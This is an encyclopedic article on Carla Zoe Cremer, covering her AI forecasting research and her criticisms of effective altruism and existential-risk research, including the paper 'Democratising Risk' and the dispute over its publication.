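# Carla Zoe Cremer's criticism of existential-risk research and effective altruism

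## Cremer's early work and first criticisms

Carla Zoe Cremer is a researcher from Germany who works on cognitive science, artificial intelligence (AI) and methods for assessing large-scale risk. Outside those fields, she is known mainly for her criticism of existential-risk research and effective altruism, the movement that funds much of it. She spent her early career in these two overlapping communities. In December 2021, she and Luke Kemp, a catastrophic-risk researcher at Cambridge, published "Democratising Risk", a paper critical of the values and methods of existential-risk research. One of the field's leading institutes was funding her doctorate at the time, and she reported that colleagues had urged her and Kemp to hold the paper back for fear of losing donors. Eleven months after the paper came out, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor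 to effective altruism, filed for bankruptcy, and people returned to her earlier warnings.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, under the usual definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life worldwide, which need not end humanity or its prospects.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In *The good delusion*, an article for the magazine 1843, Linda Kinstler (2022) traces it to a 2009 meeting in Oxford between two philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. They later founded an organisation that asked people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement's early causes were poverty and disease, which still drew the most money in 2022, but by then its career advisers were steering students towards work on AI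 and engineered pandemics.

Longtermism was behind that shift. MacAskill describes it as the view that improving the long-run future should be one of the priorities of our time. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that, in some important choices, we ought to pick the option with the best expected effect on the far future. The expected effect is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told a TED audience in 2005 that cutting existential risk within a generation by even 1% would equal saving 60 million lives. If humanity went on to settle this galaxy and its neighbours over 100 million years, he said, the figure would be 10³² lives, next to which almost any other cause looks small.

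Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in the same year to study such risks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped create, had given FHI $7.6 million since 2017, by Kinstler's count. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a closing statement, staff blamed the closure on administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze their hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

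### Career

Cremer grew up in a left-wing family on a farm near Marburg. A friend at Oxford told her about EA, Kinstler writes, and she began going to meet-ups in Munich and pledged a tenth of her income for life. In June 2017, when she was 22, the German magazine Stern ran a piece about her that contrasted an "old Zoe", who sold fair-trade coffee for charity, with a new one who looked for more effective ways to help. She eventually became a public face of the movement in Germany.

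Cremer met Bankman-Fried a year later, as she recounts in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an essay that the news site Vox published in January 2023. She was in the last year of a biology degree when a senior effective altruist suggested she consider moving across the Atlantic to trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes. She flew to Oxford to meet Bankman-Fried, who had recently started the trading firm Alameda Research. A central figure in EA had picked all the candidates.

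Cremer writes that the next day's trial session was fun at first, but that Bankman-Fried and his team had prepared badly, took twenty-minute naps, and gathered in another room to compare notes on the candidates. She cannot remember any of them asking who she was, and by halfway through the day she had given up on the job. She is the only source for this account, since Kinstler's shorter version also appears to rely on her and Bankman-Fried did not respond to Kinstler's interview requests. Cremer attributes her decision to turn down the offer to a "vaguely negative gut feeling", says she had no rational grounds for it, and does not claim to have foreseen fraud.

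She went back to her studies, which she did at ETH Zurich and LMU Munich, and then moved into research on AI and risk. The biography printed with her Vox essay lists, without dates, a winter scholarship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an affiliation with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a visit to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, and a research scholarship at FHI. According to Kinstler, she was doing research at FHI in 2019, and by February 2021 she was publishing with both FHI and Cambridge affiliations. Her Oxford doctorate in computational neuroscience was due to begin that autumn on an FHI scholarship, according to *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, a short CERN biography written before the start date.

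### Her research on AI

Cremer's two journal papers on AI make the same criticism of forecasting. Surveys had asked experts in what year machines would match people, and the answers ranged from within a decade to beyond the end of the century. Readers can't tell from these answers why the experts disagree or which of them has better reasons.

For *Deep Limitations?* (2021), Cremer therefore asked people for their reasons rather than for dates. Between 2019 and early 2020 she interviewed 25 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest were philosophers, cognitive psychologists, mathematicians, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked them all what limits deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as a route to "high-level machine intelligence". She defined that as a system that performs like an average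 adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. She chose the interviewees to get a variety of arguments, so the sample cannot show how common any view was.

The experts named 40 limitations. Cremer then sorted the arguments into optimistic and pessimistic ones and looked for issues that both camps used to support opposite conclusions. She found five:

- whether neural networks form abstract representations;
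- whether their ability to generalise should encourage anyone;
- whether they can build causal models that explain their surroundings;
- whether long-range planning will emerge from training in complex enough environments;
- whether a system has to learn by intervening in the real world.

A broader split underlay all five. Optimists thought more data and computing power might be enough, and that skills such as reasoning could appear as systems grew, while pessimists thought basic insights were missing. "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere," one told her. AI has since passed several of the supposed limits, such as those on constructing grammatical sentences, reasoning through proofs and planning long programming tasks. Cremer took no side in the paper and warned against using its data to judge progress more than a few years ahead.

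Her second paper, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), proposed a method for using expert judgement to identify developments that would give early warning of a major change in AI, as canaries once warned coal miners of bad air. Jess Whittlestone was a colleague at the Cambridge risk centre. The method starts from an event worth watching for, such as language models doing serious damage to political systems, and has three steps.

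First, researchers gather experts from several disciplines and draw up a list of milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask a machine-learning researcher what is wrong with the methods they use every day, and a psychologist which human capacities machines still lack. They would not ask the machine-learning researcher to name the milestones towards human-level AI, because that lies outside the researcher's expertise. Each limitation the experts identify then becomes a milestone. If systems need too much data, for example, the milestone is a system that needs less. Interviews supply the first list, and a survey of a larger group can check it.

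Second, the experts connect the milestones in a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A more exact graph can also show whether A is necessary for B. Drawing the arrows forces people to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken, and lets others dispute them.

Third, the researchers look for the canaries, which are the milestones with arrows running to many others. When one is reached, progress may speed up in several places at once, so it is a good moment for regulators to act and for the public to debate what it wants. Here the authors drew on participatory technology assessment, a family of methods such as citizen juries that bring non-experts into decisions about technology. They held that a small group of powerful people with a narrow perspective was shaping AI's effects, and that diverse groups reach better judgements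 because their errors tend to cancel out. Cremer later applied much the same reasoning to existential-risk research and to EA.

The method was a prototype with two worked examples, and it had not been tested to see whether canaries give warning. It also depends on capabilities arriving in a discoverable order. If the optimists Cremer interviewed were right that systems acquire many skills together as they grow, a graph of separate milestones might give little warning.

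### The 2020 post on value-alignment

On 15 July 2020 Cremer applied the same concern about narrow expertise to effective altruists themselves, in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, titled *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*. "Value-aligned" was a common term of approval in EA for people and organisations. Cremer found no clear definition of it in public writing by the movement's central organisations and leaders. It could mean supporting EA, sharing a worldview, or working on the problems that EA ranked highest. Her impression was that in practice it meant sharing enough of the community's beliefs and habits, including diet and reading, to pass some unstated threshold.

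Cremer describes a self-reinforcing loop in effective altruism. Its members want the most impact for each unit of money or time, and people who already agree waste less of both on debate, so organisations hire and fund people who agree. In her account, the people who decide on grants and jobs are already similar to one another, work in a few central institutions, and move between those that give money and those that receive it. Other members defer to them and regard this as humility.

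Cremer saw EA's regard for intelligence as a major reason the loop stayed closed. Reputation followed perceived intelligence, and members revered a small set of thinkers for it. Someone puzzled by a leader's decision might not know whether they disagreed with it or had failed to understand it, and speaking up risked making them look slow. People kept fundamental disagreements to themselves because voicing them was risky, though small ones were safe and even welcome. Outsiders had little chance of supplying the missing criticism, because members trusted each other more than they trusted academic experts. People who did not fit drifted away, so the next round of selection started from a narrower group. Cremer wrote that this process does not need bad intentions and "just needs humans."

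The damage comes through what Cremer calls "mute" and "implicit" assumptions. People do not realise they hold a mute assumption. They know an implicit assumption is one option among several, but believe it without examining it. Her suggested examples included faith in technical fixes and transhumanism, the view that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology is valuable. A group can correct such assumptions only if a member disagrees strongly enough to force an examination and is taken seriously.

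Cremer's best figures concern ethics. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, 81% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. For deontology, which centres on duties and rules, the figures were 3% and 25%. Cremer admitted that effective altruists might be right. One commenter offered a more ordinary explanation, that a movement for doing the most good will naturally attract consequentialists. But a shared ethical theory does not establish shared blind spots on everything else. As evidence of those, she relied on her own experience from 2015 to 2020 and on people who had told her privately that they agreed. She acknowledged this, called for better data, and asked for a definition of value-alignment with some measure of how much of it is useful, and for a norm of showing uncertainty more openly.

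The best reply in the comments accepted several of her complaints, including the deference to leaders and the high credence given to non-expert work by peers, but denied that they established her conclusion. The commenter argued that longtermist EA mostly tries to reduce existential risk, which is good under almost every ethical theory, and that it is more like an interest group advocating for the future than a body that will decide it. The commenter thought such a body would need to be far more diverse, but that efficiency is a virtue in an interest group.

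Cremer's post partly answers the interest-group reply. She wrote that EA had set out to research humanity's future and steer it towards a stable world, and "can no longer claim to be one advocate amongst many." Whether the reply succeeds largely depends on how much power the movement has, and on whether it is possible to pursue "reducing existential risk" without taking a view on what kind of future is worth protecting. If that is possible, the reply is a good one, but Cremer and Kemp would argue in their paper that it is not.

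The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main coordinating body, gave her post fifth place and $200 in the forum's July 2020 prize. In CEA's announcement, the judge praised her evidence that EA valued alignment highly and defined it vaguely, but wished she had given more concrete examples. Kinstler reports that the post became one of the forum's most-read pieces that year but led to no changes.

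### Whether she "turned"

The pledge, the meet-ups and the Stern profile show that Cremer took part in effective altruism, but accounts differ on whether she ever called herself an effective altruist. Kinstler describes, roughly, a turn against the movement: Cremer was an enthusiast in 2017 and a worried insider in 2019, and by July 2020 she had "stopped calling herself an EA". In the Vox essay, Cremer says she had always refused the label, though she admits to "a few months of a love affair" with the idea. The two accounts cannot both be literally true. She is the better authority on what she called herself, but she was writing after FTX's collapse, when few people wanted the label.

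Cremer's opinion of the field cooled gradually. In *Carla Zoe Cremer*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile from her time in Cambridge, she wrote that her ideas were "taken seriously" and that everyone welcomed new contributions. She probably would not have written that in 2022. Her public criticism began more than a year before "Democratising Risk", and she worked on that paper while she was a research scholar at FHI. In a later forum comment, posting as CarlaZoeC, she said she had wanted the paper to start a critical discussion within EA. FHI was still funding her doctorate in January 2023, when she wrote in Vox that she cared "rather little" whether the movement survived.

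Cremer also continued to work on AI safety. Her own list of publications and activities includes a group she started in Zurich on AI alignment, a 2023 conference poster on how the order of training examples affects generalisation, and a workshop on the security of systems with many AI agents, which she helped run at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. The list has nothing dated after 2023, though she may simply have stopped updating it. In September 2024, Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries paper reappeared as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

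## The case "Democratising Risk" makes against existential-risk research

The interest-group reply to Cremer's 2020 post depended on whether anyone can reduce existential risk without first deciding what kind of future is worth protecting. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field's leading researchers had already made that decision and built it into their definitions, estimates and advice to governments.

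"Democratising Risk" calls this outlook the techno-utopian approach (TUA), a cluster of three beliefs: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Together these beliefs lead to the argument that a future with the most advanced technology possible could hold enormous value, much of it in the lives of posthuman beings. On this view, losing the chance of that future would be an existential catastrophe, so we have an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss, by exceptional measures if necessary.

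Cremer and Kemp do not claim that everyone in the field believes all of this. They describe the TUA as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real texts match more or less closely, and compare it to capitalism, which varies between countries but is still recognisable. They cite Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers as evidence of the TUA's influence. Those papers had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while one of the few papers to offer a different framework had 24. They also list popular books, including Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which was not published until the following year.

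Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), which drew a long thread of replies. She reported that some readers of earlier drafts had told her the TUA did not exist or did not dominate the field. One commenter made the milder point that most recent work on longtermism does not rely on the TUA's assumptions. Citation counts can't settle the matter, because people cite Bostrom's definitions for many reasons, including to reject them. An ideal type is also hard to refute, because a critic can always call a dissenting author a partial case. It seems fairer to ask whose work each criticism fits, as Cremer and Kemp partly invite readers to do in a footnote. But they have kept the broader claim. In the summary that opens a reprint of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), they still write that the TUA "currently" dominates the field.

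### Whose values

Cremer and Kemp think that very few people share the techno-utopian outlook. As Cremer had done in 2020, they note that few philosophers are consequentialists (23.6% in the survey they cite), and total utilitarians are a small minority even of these. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which found that 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

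Neither survey measured what most people think. Among philosophers, deontology did hardly better than consequentialism, so the first figure mainly shows that no moral theory has majority support. The second covers only people who joined an association, and many others might like the idea of longer lives and sharper minds without joining. "Democratising Risk" admits that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises. It also mentions two studies that asked the public more directly about future people and extinction, in which the answers depended heavily on context and framing. It's plausible that few people hold the full set of views, but the paper hasn't shown it.

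Cremer and Kemp also concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but they argue that a field shouldn't rely on one unusual view when nobody knows which moral theory is right. A commenter objected that majorities have been a poor guide to morality, and that a few centuries ago most people held abhorrent views about women, animals and other races. That is a good argument against deferring to majorities, but Cremer and Kemp can accept it and still want a wider range of views.

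### Definitions of existential risk

Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He ties desirable development to technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Humanity can fail to reach that state by dying out, collapsing permanently, collapsing repeatedly, or ceasing to advance. A billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

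Cremer and Kemp overstate the point when they say that this makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. Two disasters can belong to the same category without being equally bad, and a total utilitarian would much prefer a billion years of good lives to none. Still, someone who puts no special value on technological maturity has no reason to call the peaceful plateau a catastrophe.

Ord defines an existential risk more loosely, as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He and Owen Cotton-Barratt also define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Neither definition refers to technological maturity, so in theory people with quite different values could use them.

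Cremer and Kemp doubt that the looser definitions are neutral in practice. Ord's book ends with an admiring account of expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. For people who value virtue, freedom or equality, they write, it is unclear why a future without industry would be abhorrent. Two commenters disagreed. One cited a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6%, and the other pointed out how unfree and unequal most pre-industrial societies were. These are strong reasons to fear such a future, and they don't depend on transhumanism. But they are also judgements about which futures are good, and Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition cannot work without such judgements. The looser definitions also don't specify how large a loss must be, or how likely to be permanent, to count.

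Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low, and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp argue that this order can't work, because we can't tell whether we are safe until we decide what we want to be safe from. Ord counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, so someone has to decide now which societies are dystopian. Reaching safety also involves choosing between values. If governments slow technology down, transhumanists think humanity is losing its potential, but other people think speeding it up increases the danger. So by the time the Long Reflection began, people would already have made many of the decisions it was meant to inform.

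Cremer and Kemp anticipate the best reply to this objection, which is that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike could remove most good futures. We can therefore seek safety from such risks first and argue about our potential later. Their objection works against Ord's treatment of dystopia and stagnation but has little force against his treatment of extinction. The interest-group reply likewise holds only for extinction, since a movement that only tried to prevent extinction could claim to serve nearly everyone.

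Cremer and Kemp propose to separate four subjects that the existing definitions run together:

- extinction ethics, which asks how good or bad human extinction would be on different moral views;
- existential ethics, which compares forms of society and possible futures, and so supplies the grounds for calling something an existential risk;
- catastrophic risk, the study of what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are;
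- extinction risk, the study of what makes human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes.

The last two can be studied scientifically, and researchers could pursue them without settling the first two. The split would also clear up a common confusion between existential catastrophe and extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Several commenters who disliked other parts of the paper welcomed the distinction. One suspected it would change few decisions, because people who disagree about risk disagree mostly about how events will unfold and much less about definitions. "Democratising Risk" accepts that the separation can't be complete, because judging whether a protective measure is proportionate brings existential ethics back in.

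### Lists of hazards

Many books on existential risk go through a list of hazards that includes engineered pandemics, artificial general intelligence, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. Cremer and Kemp object that such hazards interact with each other and with weaknesses in society. They prefer a four-part model from climate science and disaster research. The hazard is what does the harm, vulnerability is whatever allows it to do so much harm, and exposure is the extent to which people are in its path. The fourth part is the response, because what people do about one danger can create another.

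"Democratising Risk" uses the example of solar geoengineering, in which governments would put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The particles don't appear to pose a direct threat of global catastrophe, so a list of hazards would probably leave them out. But they only mask the warming. The greenhouse gases stay in the air, so someone has to keep replacing the particles. If a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the replacement for a long period, the hidden warming would arrive quickly, in what researchers call a termination shock, and hit a world already in crisis. In the case of a war, the war is the hazard, the dependence on constant upkeep is the vulnerability, nearly everyone is exposed, and the geoengineering is a response that made the disaster worse. An analyst who assessed the war and the particles separately would miss much of the damage.

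"Democratising Risk" rejects the sharp line between existential risks and other global catastrophes, arguing that nobody understands societies well enough to say which disasters would change humanity's course. The paper considers it naive to ask whether climate change "is an existential risk" and proposes asking instead how much it raises the chance of extinction, given the state the world is in.

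Other researchers had already made some of these points. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, observed that most studies of existential risk examine threats one by one, although global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads it and a failure to limit the damage. Cremer and Kemp cite several alternative frameworks and complain that few people use them. But their paper has no worked assessment that ranks the risks differently, so it is hard to know whether a richer model would move money away from AI or only describe the same priorities in more detail. They clearly suspect it would move money, since they think AI ranks high partly because nobody can rule out the stories about how it might kill everyone. One commenter replied that a speculative risk "can kill you just as well" as a familiar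 one.

### Expected value

Bostrom's best-known calculation, as Cremer and Kemp quote it, starts from 10⁵⁴ people who might exist in the future. His 2013 paper instead counts 10⁵⁴ years of life, lived by simulated minds, which it equates to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The confusion between people and life-years makes no practical difference at this scale. If the figure of 10⁵² lives has a 1% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁵⁰. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then gain an expected 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom wrote that such a reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰, so he understated the result ten-billion-fold on his own assumptions.

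Cremer and Kemp object that nobody has reliable probabilities for such events, that the values come from one contested moral view, and that multiplying the two gives a figure that looks like a measurement anyway. Beard and colleagues largely support the objection about probabilities. They reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, found no single best method, and found that researchers often cited poorly made estimates when better ones existed. Two groups had used the same simple model of how influenza research might start a pandemic, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues still called for better methods rather than for giving up on numbers, because they think researchers need estimates of some kind to choose which risks to work on and to weigh one risk against another.

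Even perfect probabilities would not solve the problem of Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger says he is a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, the expected payoff is still 1,000 happy days, so he ought to hand over the wallet. However much he doubts the stranger, a large enough promise will outweigh the doubt. Cremer and Kemp say that researchers usually avoid the problem by insisting that an AI disaster is not improbable, which doesn't tell anyone what to do about improbable risks. They suggest a threshold or a plausibility test to keep the field from focusing on highly improbable events.

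John Halstead, whose online document on climate change the paper criticises, replied on the forum that such a threshold would also rule out voting. He wrote that in most US states the chance that one vote matters is below one in 10 million. He added that Bostrom and others with similar views had been the first to raise these problems in the academic literature, and were doing most of the work on them. His voting example is a good objection to a numerical cut-off, but a weaker one to a test of plausibility, which "Democratising Risk" defines as consistency with background knowledge. We know how elections work and that single votes occasionally decide them, and we have no such knowledge about wizards. But that test might exclude very little, because many strange disasters are consistent with what we know.

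Another commenter questioned how much any of this depends on techno-utopia, and gave the example of someone who has no interest in posthumans, wants 8 billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and values future generations at 1% of the present one. If each life lasts 80 years, that is 1,250 generations, or 10 trillion lives. Valued at 1% each, they count as much as 100 billion present lives, about 12 times today's population. The commenter concluded that for many practical purposes this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

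The example shows that concern for the far future doesn't depend on transhumanism or a settled galaxy. It still requires adding up the value of people who do not yet exist, which many moral views reject. The two people would also disagree about tiny probabilities. Bostrom's risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰, applied to 100 billion lives, is worth a billionth of one life. Someone with these modest values would work hard to remove a 1% chance of extinction but would ignore the calculations that Cremer and Kemp find most alarming. Cremer may be close to this position. In a question-and-answer comment under her post, she wrote that she and Kemp were both longtermists, "probs just not the techno utopian kind".

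### Dangerous remedies

Cremer and Kemp's worst fear for the field is that research on catastrophes will help cause one. They call the danger created by a protective measure "response risk", and their main historical evidence is the use of emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. American presidents gained the authority to order a nuclear launch alone because of the threat of sudden nuclear war. "Democratising Risk" also cites a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't establish that the provisions caused the deaths, since governments may use such powers when things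 are already going badly. The historical cases are stronger evidence, and a government could seek much broader powers to prevent extinction than it took to fight terrorism.

Cremer and Kemp's chief example from within the field is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom considered the possibility that some future invention will destroy civilisation by default, for instance by letting almost anyone build a weapon of mass destruction. He argued that such a world might need global governance and preventive policing backed by surveillance of everyone. He described a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that each citizen would wear, and "freedom officers" who would monitor the recordings and could send in police or drones. Cremer and Kemp wrote that he "argues for the need for" such surveillance and called it his "preferred solution".

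A commenter on Cremer's post called this very uncharitable. Bostrom's argument was conditional, he had said he was unsure the hypothesis was true, and he had written at length about how surveillance and world government could go wrong, including by helping despots. Cremer answered that it "doesn't matter whether Nick Bostrom speculates or wants to implement surveillance globally", because what matters is who reads him and how they interpret him. Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had promoted the idea in a TED talk. He had also written a magazine article that ends by addressing readers who can influence policing or global governance. The commenter replied that the paper should then have both reported Bostrom's caveats and argued that they were too weak.

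The commenter was right that Cremer and Kemp dropped the condition from their main description of Bostrom's argument, and a footnote mentioning the speculative reading does not fix this. Cremer's answer addresses what others might do with Bostrom's claim rather than what he claimed. That is a fair concern, but she could show only that he had sought a policy audience, and gave no case of an official acting on the idea. Her best evidence is his statement in the policy box that, in some scenarios, the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology. If so, governments would have to build it before the hypothesis was confirmed, and the condition in his argument offers less protection than his defenders suggest.

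### Slowing technology or stopping it

Not building the dangerous invention would also make the surveillance unnecessary. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field rarely considers this option, and they offer two explanations. The first is technological determinism. Bostrom conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development stops, and others think military and economic competition makes it almost certain that states will build powerful technologies. The second is that techno-utopians don't want to stop developing technology. Cremer and Kemp note that researchers are readier to propose bans on risky biology than on AI, and suggest this is because AI is central to the techno-utopian future.

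The field's usual proposal was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies will prove dangerous, and why fine-tuning the development of many connected technologies should be easier than a ban. One forum commenter found it egregious that they had not set out the case for the other side. Cremer replied that there were arguments for the idea but no peer-reviewed evidence. One such argument is that a ban needs almost every country to comply, while a single willing country can develop a vaccine. The two policies also overlap, since a moratorium is the most extreme way to slow a technology.

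The main evidence in "Democratising Risk" that bans can work is a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which the United States had tried in Vietnam. A commenter found that the paper's source also described serious technical obstacles, so the treaty may have stopped something that was failing anyway. AI and biotechnology attract far more investment than weather modification did. Others saw a tension in the paper because a worldwide ban on research would need some surveillance and considerable global coordination, both of which Cremer and Kemp distrust.

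The second explanation, that techno-utopians don't want to stop, is doubtful because someone who accepted the whole techno-utopian argument could support a very long pause. Under Bostrom's definition, only a permanent halt is a catastrophe. In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper that Cremer and Kemp name among the clearest statements of the TUA, he argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Natural risks are no reason to hurry either. Ord warned that they would ensure our destruction if we gave up further technology, but his best guess of their size is at most 0.05% per century, which implies an average wait of 200,000 years or more before they destroy us.

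The complaint about AI was roughly fair as a description of the field's public writing in 2021. *The Precipice* recommended research on making advanced AI safe and did not recommend delaying its development. One commenter said they had "regularly seen" proposals in the community to stop or regulate AI, but when another asked for public examples, nobody gave any.

The complaint is now out of date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's own organisations, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That same month Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI-safety researcher and a transhumanist, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and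 broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

Yudkowsky's example counts against the idea that wanting a techno-utopian future makes people unwilling to stop. Determinism is harder to judge, because many people in the field now think a halt is worth demanding, but no government has yet shown it can enforce one on a technology this valuable.

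## The dispute over publishing the paper

Cremer announced "Democratising Risk" on the EA Forum in December 2021. She wrote little about the paper's arguments and mostly described how people in the field had treated her and Kemp while they were writing it. The paper had reached version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed drafts. Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. They called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written, and said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. They had also considered publishing it anonymously.

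Cremer wrote that many reviewers had disagreed respectfully and improved the paper, but that others had accused her and her co-author of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. She said that some people had insisted that the community welcomed criticism and then "tried to prevent this paper from being published". They were often senior scholars, and she thought they acted largely out of fear that the paper would offend important funders.

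### What Cremer could and could not know

Cremer witnessed part of this herself, since she read the reviews, took part in the arguments and heard the warnings. The scholars told her and Kemp in private that criticising central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. If she reported this accurately, it is good evidence of what the scholars feared, but no evidence of what funders would have done. She and Kemp admitted this, writing, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She kept the scholars' names private, so nobody else can ask for their version. In her post she speaks for Kemp as well, but the fuller account in later comments is hers.

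A commenter asked what Cremer meant by "tried to prevent", which could describe anything from blunt advice to a threat. She later used milder wording in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, writing that some effective altruists had "urged us not to publish" because they thought the authors' institutions might vanish and the paper might cost the movement vital donations. She did not describe an order or an explicit threat in either place. But she wrote on the forum that some of these people had influence over the funding and jobs of junior researchers, and a junior researcher would find it hard to ignore their advice.

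One commenter suspected her of exaggerating, because most of the post was about how brave it had been to write the paper. Her former adviser at FHI replied that they had discussed the paper several times while she was working on it, and that her concern was genuine. The commenter accepted this and became less suspicious. The adviser had not reviewed the paper and had no first-hand knowledge of the exchanges with reviewers, so the reply supports her sincerity more than her account of events. Another commenter supported her account more directly, saying they had heard the same warning about criticism and funding "multiple times from different sources in EA".

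Cremer's weakest claim was that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. She gave no figures, and she and Kemp could have produced this pattern themselves if they sought out likely sceptics among committed effective altruists.

### Why researchers might fear funders

According to Cremer and Kemp, institutions that focus on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. At Oxford, much of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. Besides its grants to FHI, it had given over $35 million to CEA, $12 million to the university's Global Priorities Institute and over $10 million to the careers service 80,000 Hours since 2017 or 2018, according to *The good delusion*. Academics could still apply for government grants, as one commenter pointed out, but a researcher whose work appealed mainly to effective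 altruists had few other sources of funding.

Like Cremer's colleagues, many of the disenchanted effective altruists Kinstler interviewed were worried. They did not want her to name them because they thought the community might respond by giving them less funding or fewer professional opportunities. A CEA spokesman denied that it would.

The fear made less sense for Kemp's centre in Cambridge. A commenter who had worked at CEA for three years, and was about to join Open Philanthropy, searched the foundation's grants database, found nothing for the centre, and wrote that "Open Phil can't cut funding it doesn't provide." FHI did depend on the foundation, but the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would cost the institute its grants, because Open Philanthropy had funded dozens of AI organisations and some of their researchers had surely disagreed with it.

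Another commenter suggested a different reason for the warnings. Much of EA's money came from a few very rich people who trusted its leading figures, so criticism of those figures might put off future rich donors even if no foundation ever punished a critic. Cremer wrote in Vox that colleagues worried about losing donations, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a fear of retaliation.

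### The funders' replies

Several people with influence over grants replied in the comments. MacAskill wrote that it pained him that people had discouraged Cremer and Kemp from publishing. He said he was excited to fund in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism, gave his email address and promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January. A grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against Cremer, Kemp or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Someone speaking for Open Philanthropy agreed, and said that whoever had warned the pair about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which distributes donors' money to projects in the movement, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas.

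Cremer thanked the people who made these clear public commitments, but she had not accused Open Philanthropy of punishing anyone. In her reply to the commenter who was about to join the foundation, she said that she too had seen too little evidence to justify the scholars' reaction, and that her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was concerned that people lower down had believed funders would retaliate and had acted on that belief. Researchers who depend on a foundation can still discourage each other from criticising it, even if the foundation tolerates criticism.

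Some of the reassurances also came with a condition. One person who recommended grants wrote that criticism of orthodox views was a strong point in an applicant's favour "so long as it's well argued". The condition is reasonable, but it leaves funders to judge whether criticism of their own views is well argued. Commenters argued at length about how to keep disagreement with a conclusion from affecting a judgement of quality, and one concluded that this might be "unavoidably hard".

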